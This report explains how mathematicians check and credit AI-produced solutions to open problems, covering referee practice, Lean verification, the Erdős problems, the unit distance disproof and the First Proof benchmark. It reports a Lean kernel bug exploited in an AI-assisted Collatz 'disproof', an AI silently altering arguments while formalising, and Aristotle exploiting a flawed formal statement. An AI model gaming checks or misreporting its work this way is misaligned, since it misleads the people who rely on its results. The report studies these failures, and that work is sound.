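# How scientists check and credit AI solutions to open research problems

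## How a research result is accepted and credited

In 2025, there were only isolated reports of AI results on open research problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who build and use the proof-checking program Lean, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

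An open problem is a stated research question to which nobody knows of a published answer. The AI systems in this report are large language models ("models" for short), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers' customs for accepting and crediting results are much older than these models, and they depend in several ways on the author being a person with a reputation.

### Referees and reuse

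A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted results to a new claim, so in principle a reader can check it from the text alone. In practice, authors leave out the steps they consider routine, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to follow. They usually post the paper on a preprint server, a public site for papers that no journal has yet reviewed, and then send it to a journal, whose editor asks an expert (the referee) for a report.

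*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and on about 100 referee reports. At the most prestigious journals, an editor first asks senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters. Only the papers they like are then checked for correctness, often by someone younger. Usually one person does this, because the work is slow. Interviewees said an ordinary report takes eight to ten hours, and one remembered working only on one paper for six weeks.

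Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the places where earlier attempts failed, and one interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because the difficulty had to be there. They also check closely when a result looks too strong for its methods or the level of detail suddenly drops. They give little attention to steps that seem plausible. One referee admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believing the rest. Referees place more trust in authors with a good record, but only in the areas where they earned it.

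Referees seldom find outright errors. More often they find a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow, and the author fills it. Occasionally the gap is a real flaw in the proof. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more), the referee Nick Katz emailed him many questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had not noticed it when he attended Wiles's earlier lecture course on the same proof.

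A published result is more likely to be correct, but mathematicians do not treat publication as a guarantee. Their confidence grows as others build on the theorem without finding problems. People who try to use a result, quite often its original authors, find most of the errors that referees miss, so a mistake in a paper that nobody uses can remain indefinitely. Mathematicians also do not always reach agreement. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement in number theory, in 2012, and a journal of which he is chief editor published it in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had argued that it does not prove the conjecture, and Greiffenhagen found that many mathematicians suspend judgement.

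Papers by models strain this system in two ways. First, they add to the number of papers to check when referees are already short of time. A model can produce an argument that looks convincing and takes an expert a long while to fault, as the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi (2026) in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* Second, referees can't safely skip the easy steps on the assumption that an author who managed the hard ones got the easy ones right. The models of 2025 made basic errors no trained person would make while also having subtle and correct ideas, the Zurich mathematician Johannes Schmitt observed, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

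### How physicists check a derivation

Theoretical physicists rarely write proofs in the mathematician's sense. A derivation may drop small terms or replace a sum with an integral without justification, and colleagues judge it largely by testing its results.

A common test is to check that a new formula reproduces a trusted older one in a limiting case. Einstein's formula for the kinetic energy of a mass m moving at speed v is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. At speeds far below c, it reduces to Newton's ½mv². This test catches many slips, but it cannot confirm the formula. The next term in the expansion is ⅜mv⁴/c², and a wrong formula with ⅝ instead of ⅜ would also pass. Numerical calculation is better at finding such an error. At half the speed of light the two versions differ by about ten per cent, so a physicist can tell which is wrong by computing the energy directly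 from the underlying equations.

Physicists need experiments to tell whether the equations describe nature. Einstein's theory of gravity won support in 1915 because it accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, that Newton's theory left unexplained. For many theoretical results, physicists can't make such a measurement, so they have to rely on limiting cases, numerical calculations and a second derivation by another route. Referees in the laboratory sciences also take a good deal on trust, since nobody visits the lab to repeat the work. One editor whom Greiffenhagen interviewed thought that for this reason other disciplines have no real counterpart to the mathematical referee who checks the details.

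### Correct, new, and an answer to the question

Anyone checking a claimed solution to an open problem has to determine whether it is correct, whether it is new, and whether it answers the question as posed. A solution can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third.

It is easy to overlook whether a solution is new, because a problem is called open when people don't know of a solution, even if one exists. A problem may stay on a list for decades even though its solution has been published in an obscure journal. Models have been trained on far more of the literature than any person has read, and Quanta Magazine reported that in the years before 2025, much of their apparent power in mathematics seemed to come from finding forgotten proofs. Finding a proof is useful, but it is different from solving the problem, and a model may reproduce an old argument without naming its source. A literature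 search can miss an earlier solution, so any judgment that a result is new remains provisional.

A correct result may still not answer the question that was meant. The person who posed the problem may have worded it so loosely that a trivial example satisfies the wording but misses the point, or the solver may prove a weaker or related statement. This also happened before AI. Greiffenhagen cites a study by the sociologist Claude Rosental of a disputed theorem about fuzzy logic, in which the specialists argued less about whether the theorem was correct than about what it demonstrated.

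### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

A proof assistant is software in which a person or a model writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. Mathematicians favour Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. The user first writes the claim to be proved as code, called the formal statement, and then writes the proof. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. The kernel applies the same checks whether a human, a search routine or an AI found the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where producing a certificate may be very hard but checking it is routine.

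Lean users share a library, Mathlib, so that they don't have to prove everything from the axioms of logic each time. Human experts review its definitions and theorems before they are added. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib's 2.5 million lines of code.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. But an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declare an extra axiom, so a careful checker has Lean list every axiom on which the theorem depends. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also stresses that the validity of a proof is separate from the meaning of its statement, which no kernel can check.

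Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. His two lines of Lean define a statement called FermatsLastTheorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This looks like the famous theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. The code still compiles because Lean allows definitions of false statements, but a proof of this one cannot compile.

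Someone could instead prove the opposite in a line or two and announce that Lean had verified a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel would have checked the proof correctly, but the announcement would be nonsense. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because nothing fails. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, and a proof would go through at once.

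Anyone who reads Lean can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's two lines, but checking other statements requires much more reading. In November 2026, when Buzzard was writing, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Buzzard would ask four questions about any Lean proof, the first being whether its statement is right.

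The code that comes with a paper can prove the theorem even if the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this can happen when an AI is told to translate a written proof until Lean accepts it, because the AI may change the argument without reporting it.

The kernel can also be at fault. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple repeated operation on whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The file exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a false statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because that version had an unrelated bug.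 Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner, who created that kernel project, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to.

### The falling cost of formalisation

Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's code, used to be so laborious that few people attempted it for a major theorem. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack fruit. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, according to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. Hales reports that formalising the proof took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of code.

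AI models then learned to translate proofs into a form that computers can check. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem with an AI that still needed human help whenever it got stuck. By January 2026 Josef Urban had produced 130,000 lines of formalised textbook topology in two weeks. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

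That is about 1.2 million lines a day, compared with roughly 25,000 lines per person per year for Kepler. The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because AI-written proofs are wordy (Math Inc. cut one of its own from about 500,000 lines to 200,000), the two theorems differ, and work-years leave out the cost of computing. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, work that would have taken a team many years now takes two weeks. Some of the burden has moved to the people who check the proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat code, and he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena.

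### What credit is for

Researchers give most of the recognition for a result to whoever found it first. They call this priority, and a dated preprint usually establishes who has it. Someone who independently proves the same theorem a month later can expect much less recognition, unless the method is new. Hiring committees and grant panels judge researchers by their results, so priority helps them get jobs and funding.

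Authorship also identifies who is responsible for errors. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study agreed that correctness is above all the author's responsibility, and they disapproved of young mathematicians who wait for a journal's verdict before relying on their own theorem. "If you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?" one asked. Referees check work less closely when its author has a good reputation, and a serious mistake damages that reputation, so their trust has some basis. An AI model can't be held responsible in this way, and publishers who refuse to list one as an author reason similarly. OpenAI put its own name in the author line of 722 articles in October 2026, which Benjamin Friedman called highly unusual for mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

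Credit for ideas is harder to divide than blame for errors. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and his colleagues asked a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a conjecture in geometry. The mathematicians saw from its proof how the general argument should go, sketched it, and had the model fill in the details. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Vakil questioned who should get credit for that idea.

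Founders of prizes for open problems have tended to require time before a solution is accepted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules, as Greiffenhagen quotes them, require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. Paul Wolfskehl's 1906 prize for Fermat's Last Theorem also required a two-year wait.

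## How the Erdős problems community checks AI answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and often offered prize money for an answer. They range from curiosities to central questions of their field. In late 2025 the problems became an informal test of whether AI models could do new mathematics, and amateurs, academics and companies posted answers. Volunteers on one website did most of the checking.

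### Bloom's website and Tao's wiki

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched erdosproblems.com in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which Erdős problems people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Where Erdős had worded a problem ambiguously, Bloom chose the most sensible reading. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, he marked 111 open problems as solved, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

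In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section to the site, and it became a fast and public form of refereeing. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on problem 1102. Later the same day Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, claimed to have found a flaw. After a quick exchange, van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. Tao had volunteered to check it. The site can't require anyone to read a proof, so one that interests nobody may go unchecked.

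Tao also started a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each problem. It separates proofs that a model produced alone from those that people and models produced together. Other categories cover models that only found an existing paper or formalised a known proof. The wiki also marks model-written proofs whose results somebody later found in the literature. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the wiki showed in early 2026 that AI had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, a model had built an original proof with little human help. By August 2026, Bloom's database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

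### Old solutions reported as new ones

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, thought problem 339 on the site looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened, since the model had found existing papers with solutions he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Such papers can be very hard to find. Google's Gemini later found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had not noticed that it settled the question.

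Even people who were trying to avoid this mistake made it. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of problems. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved autonomously and no human had solved before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

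By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, to formally check the logic. That step could not have caught the Christmas mistake, because a proof assistant has no record of who proved what. The site relies on enough knowledgeable people looking in the right places to determine whether a solution is new.

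Problems listed as open sometimes have forgotten solutions. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open. Gemini solved four and found old solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of its successes were rediscoveries.

### Problem 124 and the missing hypothesis

Problem 124 starts with a set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and lists the powers of each: 1, 3, 9, 27, … for 3; 1, 4, 16, … for 4; and 1, 7, 49, … for 7. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. His question covers any bases d, all at least 3, whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, which add up to exactly 1.

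At the end of November 2025, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved the statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. Its co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Replying to Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) on the Lean community's message board, Kevin Buzzard first wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was the right one.

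The formal statement matched the problem on Bloom's page. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, wrote there that he believed it was a faithful formalisation of a slightly stronger claim. The trouble came from Erdős himself, who had stated the problem in three papers and left out a hypothesis in two of them. The harder version excludes the smallest powers, such as 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor.

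With the 1s allowed, the problem follows in a few lines from the known result Brown's criterion. It says that if the entries are sorted by size and none is more than 1 larger than the sum of those before it, then every whole number is a sum of entries. If the next entry is N, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), so the powers of all the bases together add up to at least N − 1, which is just enough to meet the criterion. Without the 1s, this argument fails at the first step.

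Aristotle's proof was valid and answered a question that Erdős had put in print. Nobody had noticed since then that this version was easy. But the harder version was still open, so the announcement that AI had solved a decades-old conjecture misled people. Lean could not check whether the statement was the intended one, as with Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. On problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting a mistake in the formal statement, according to a post by the mathematical physicist John Baez.

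### Price's prompt on primitive sets

On 13 April 2026, Price gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history. In his prompt, which a reader copied into pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, Price told the model not to search the internet, called the task a test of creative proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model answered after 80 minutes.

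The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n, where log is the natural logarithm. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford proved in 2022 that the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, its score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this but had only reached an upper limit of about 1.399.

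The model's proof uses chains of divisors. Each chain starts at a large number and continues by repeated division, such as 12, 6, 2, 1. Every number in a chain divides the ones before it, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. If a chain is chosen at random so that each number n from x upwards lies on it with probability about 1/(n log n), then adding these probabilities over a primitive set gives the average number of its members on the chain. That average is at most 1, so the score is at most about 1.

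The hard part is finding a rule for choosing factors that gives the right probabilities. Earlier proofs had in effect always removed the largest prime factor. This rule favours numbers whose largest prime is unusually small, and in its simplest form gives a limit of only 1.78. In the new proof, each step divides a number n by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. Each power of a prime p that divides n is chosen with probability log p/log n. From 12, the chain goes to 6 with probability 28 per cent (dividing by 2), to 3 with 28 per cent (dividing by 4) and to 4 with 44 per cent (dividing by 3). The probabilities add up to 100 per cent because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The rule preserves the weight 1/(n log n) almost exactly. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by log x.

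Price could not judge the answer himself, so he sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw text was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*). But he called the underlying argument a "Book Proof", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Lichtman and Tao wrote a shorter version. The company Math Inc. formalised a version of the proof in Lean with its AI system Gauss, and Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to formalise a new proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem.

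In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao divides this work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. By digesting, he means explaining the proof clearly and placing it among past and future work. AI had made generating and verifying proofs very fast, but digesting them still took experts much longer.

Commenters also asked whether the model had just been lucky. One pointed out that people were running models thousands of times on the Erdős problems and reporting mostly the successes, and asked for repeat runs with a promise to publish the failures too. Arb Research then ran GPT-5.4 Pro ten times on the problem, asking it not to search the internet. According to the comments on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, eight runs ended with a claimed proof, and almost all used random chains, though none used the rule from Price's run. Some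 gave a sharper formula. So the success was not just luck, and the problem was easier than its history suggested. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on it had made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

Ten runs on a problem already known to be solvable are weak evidence about the rest of the list. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5 per cent, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

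Price was fortunate to know Barreto. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that the site now receives papers of 100 to 200 pages from people who had an AI produce the proof, check it and write it up, and that nobody is going to read them.

### The unit distance conjecture

One Erdős problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

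In 1946, Erdős found a way to get more pairs of points at distance 1 by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, four along the axes and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances and raises the count to about 6n. Some longer distances occur in more directions but need a larger grid. The best compromise gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

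On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced on its website that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof gives arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ > 0 is fixed.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, treated as the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so moving any point by this amount produces a unit distance. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, while the model fixed a set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of these primes splits into more and more factors. The number of available unit steps then grows exponentially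 with the system's degree.

The proof treats each system as a grid in a space of many dimensions, takes all the points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. The number of points also grows exponentially, so the number of unit steps grows fast enough by comparison only if certain quantities, which depend on how sparse the system is, don't grow too fast. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of number systems in which these quantities grow slowly enough.

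### Who checked the disproof

OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. Sellke and Sawhney, who had both joined the company by then, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Litt writes in the paper that accompanied the announcement, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), that he needed little time to convince himself that the proof was correct. The paper has nine authors, but this does not amount to nine independent checks. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

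The mathematicians checked the proof mainly by rewriting it. The model's version used many primes at once and had to balance them carefully against the sparseness of the number systems. Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that high powers of a single prime are enough, and the paper works through an example with the prime 101. The new proof takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, Sawin's coauthor, thinks the checking went smoothly because the proof was short, and that people might have been less willing to examine the details of a longer one.

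This version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

Computer checks followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formalisation in 14,831 lines of Lean, and a separate one by a system called Aleph Prover runs to about 33,000 lines. Both assume two older results, from the work of Golod and Shafarevich, without proving them in Lean. For the shorter version, people compared the statements of these results with the published sources. This leaves little room for error, but Lean has not checked the whole proof from the axioms.

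### How they divided the credit

For problem 1196, Bloom's page credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price", and thanks Price. He also co-wrote the paper with seven others, including Tao and Lichtman. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify what the models give him, so his co-authors had to vouch for the result. Alexeev and colleagues disclose which theorems the model proved in autonomous runs and which it only helped with, and say that the human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs. Van Doorn says that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers.

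The original paper on unit distances lists only "OpenAI" as its author. On their first page, Alon and colleagues credit the theorem to the company's model and claim credit only for the simplified and somewhat more general proof. They also name earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof relies on, including Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

The model's paper had not properly cited closely related earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, explains that this is a new kind of problem because when a human author leaves out such references, colleagues assume that the author didn't know the work and had the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their work for a headline result that might be worth a lot of money.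 He has no answer, and existing citation customs don't settle the question.

### Neglected problems

Sceptics had a good case in early 2026. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone, with no wider consequences, and that solutions to the obscure ones are rarely worth sending to a journal. If hardly anyone has tried a problem, the fact that it is still open is weak evidence that it is hard. Litt said at the time that parts of the internet had vastly overhyped every result.

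Bloom thought that some people had taken this too far and now believed all the problems were trivial. On 16 April he published a list of ten problems that mathematicians had studied intensively for decades, including the unit distance problem. OpenAI announced its disproof five weeks later. Noga Alon of Princeton writes that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. The method from problem 1196 also settled further conjectures about primitive sets, and Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to the unit distance proof to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture.

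A weaker form of the objection still holds, which is that experts had worked on these problems but neglected the approach that succeeded. Most believed the unit distance conjecture and so spent little time trying to refute it, and few people in the field knew the necessary number theory. Wood thinks her co-authors would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one a month earlier, but she adds that nobody would have had a reason to do so without the model's proof. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

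Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that this proof needs few, and that "look for a counterexample" is among the most valuable. But he also expects models to soon solve many problems whose solutions nobody could dismiss as needing only a few hints.

Bloom and the research group Epoch AI have since set up a harder test. He picked 68 especially interesting and difficult problems from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. In the accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom and his co-authors point out that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. By the autumn, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath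 Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems in his career, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them.

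## First Proof, a test with ten unpublished problems

People mostly report the Erdős problems that models solve, so the announced solutions don't show how often models succeed. Epoch AI calls them a numerator without a denominator. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tries to supply the denominator by giving AI systems a fixed set of problems and looking at every answer.

### Ten questions with encrypted answers

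On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. The organisers had a proof of each, at most about five pages long. They had never posted these proofs online or presented them in a talk, so a model could not copy them. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and released them late on 13 February, California time, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof*.

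Daniel Spielman of Yale contributed a question about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. Once every vertex has a number, each edge contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends, and the graph's score is the sum of these squares. A set of vertices is ε-light if the edges between its vertices contribute at most a fraction ε of the score, whatever the numbers are.

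Suppose a graph has 100 vertices, each joined to all the others. If one vertex gets 1, another gets −1 and the rest get 0, the score is 200. A set of ten vertices that includes both contributes 20, exactly a tenth. No other choice of numbers gives this set a larger share, so it is 0.1-light and holds a tenth of the vertices. Adding an eleventh vertex would raise the contribution to 22, above the limit of 20. Spielman asked whether something similar is true of every graph. Specifically, he asked whether there is a fixed number c > 0 such that one can always find an ε-light set with at least a fraction cε of the vertices, and the answer is yes.

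The organisers first tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. On Spielman's question, ChatGPT said it could not find an answer and instead proved that c can't be more than ½. Gemini claimed a full proof, but it became vague before the end. On another question, both models kept offering a standard method that the wording expressly ruled out. Only questions 9 and 10 got correct answers. The answer to question 10 was better than the one by Tamara Kolda, who posed the question, but she then found its main idea in an existing paper, so keeping a proof private doesn't keep the ideas behind it out of a model's training data.

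### What the teams sent in

Anyone could take part in February, and the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers, so there is no official count of correct answers. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking answers almost as soon as the organisers published their proofs. Some others were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, the small team of Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported two answers that they were still auditing. OpenAI and Google gave fuller accounts.

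OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published ten attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that five were probably right. It had at first thought the same of its answer to problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI staff also helped the model by suggesting strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, asking it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picking the best of several attempts for some problems. They didn't keep clear transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, so nobody can work out how much the model contributed to the five.

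Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini that can decline to answer. It produced its proofs without human help. The company ran two versions, and both answered the same six problems and declined the other four. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report six problems solved, but they count only the better of the two answers to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Experts agreed that eight of the twelve answers were right. They rejected three: one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one used a technical term in an outdated sense.

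Experts disagreed about the twelfth answer, to problem 8. Three outside specialists accepted it before the deadline. Then a mathematician at Google expressed doubts, and the team asked for more opinions until seven people had judged it, five of whom accepted it and two of whom rejected it. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether a sketchy step in the middle needed only a minor revision.

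### Referees and scores

For later rounds the organisers ran the systems themselves, allowing one attempt per problem, 24 hours and no human input. They tested only publicly available models, either alone or inside a harness, which is software that calls models many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. In June, thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the anonymised answers, with at least two reports on each. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Correcting a mathematical error counted as a minor revision if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to do it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

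*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports verdicts on 39 answers, of which 17 passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. In October the organisers added penalties for wrong answers, to discourage systems from answering without a proof. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and 0.5 counted as correct.

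| Round | System | Answers offered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA harness | 10 | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize (open-weight model) | 10 | 0 |

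In June, ProofCouncil lost its tenth answer to server errors at OpenAI, and a software fault damaged some of Momus's runs. By October, each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, even though the organisers had raised the page limit for human proofs from 8 in June to 12. First Proof (2026) plans the next round for January 2027.

Ten problems are too few to rank systems that are one or two points apart, and the scores are weak evidence of how a system would do on harder questions. GPT-6 Astra scored seven out of ten on First Proof but solved only two of Bloom's 68 selected Erdős problems, where it had to write its proofs in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. Specialists had already solved the First Proof problems in a few pages each, sometimes within days. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that his problem, which no system solved in June, took him two weeks at a third of his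 working time.

Some of the correct answers went further than the organisers' own solutions. On a June problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil took a different approach from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

### The price of a wrong answer

A list of solved problems leaves out the wrong answers and the time experts spent on them. In June, 22 of the 39 answers failed. At least five of these included a statement that they were incomplete, which makes a referee's job easier. Others were presented as full proofs, so referees had to read them carefully.

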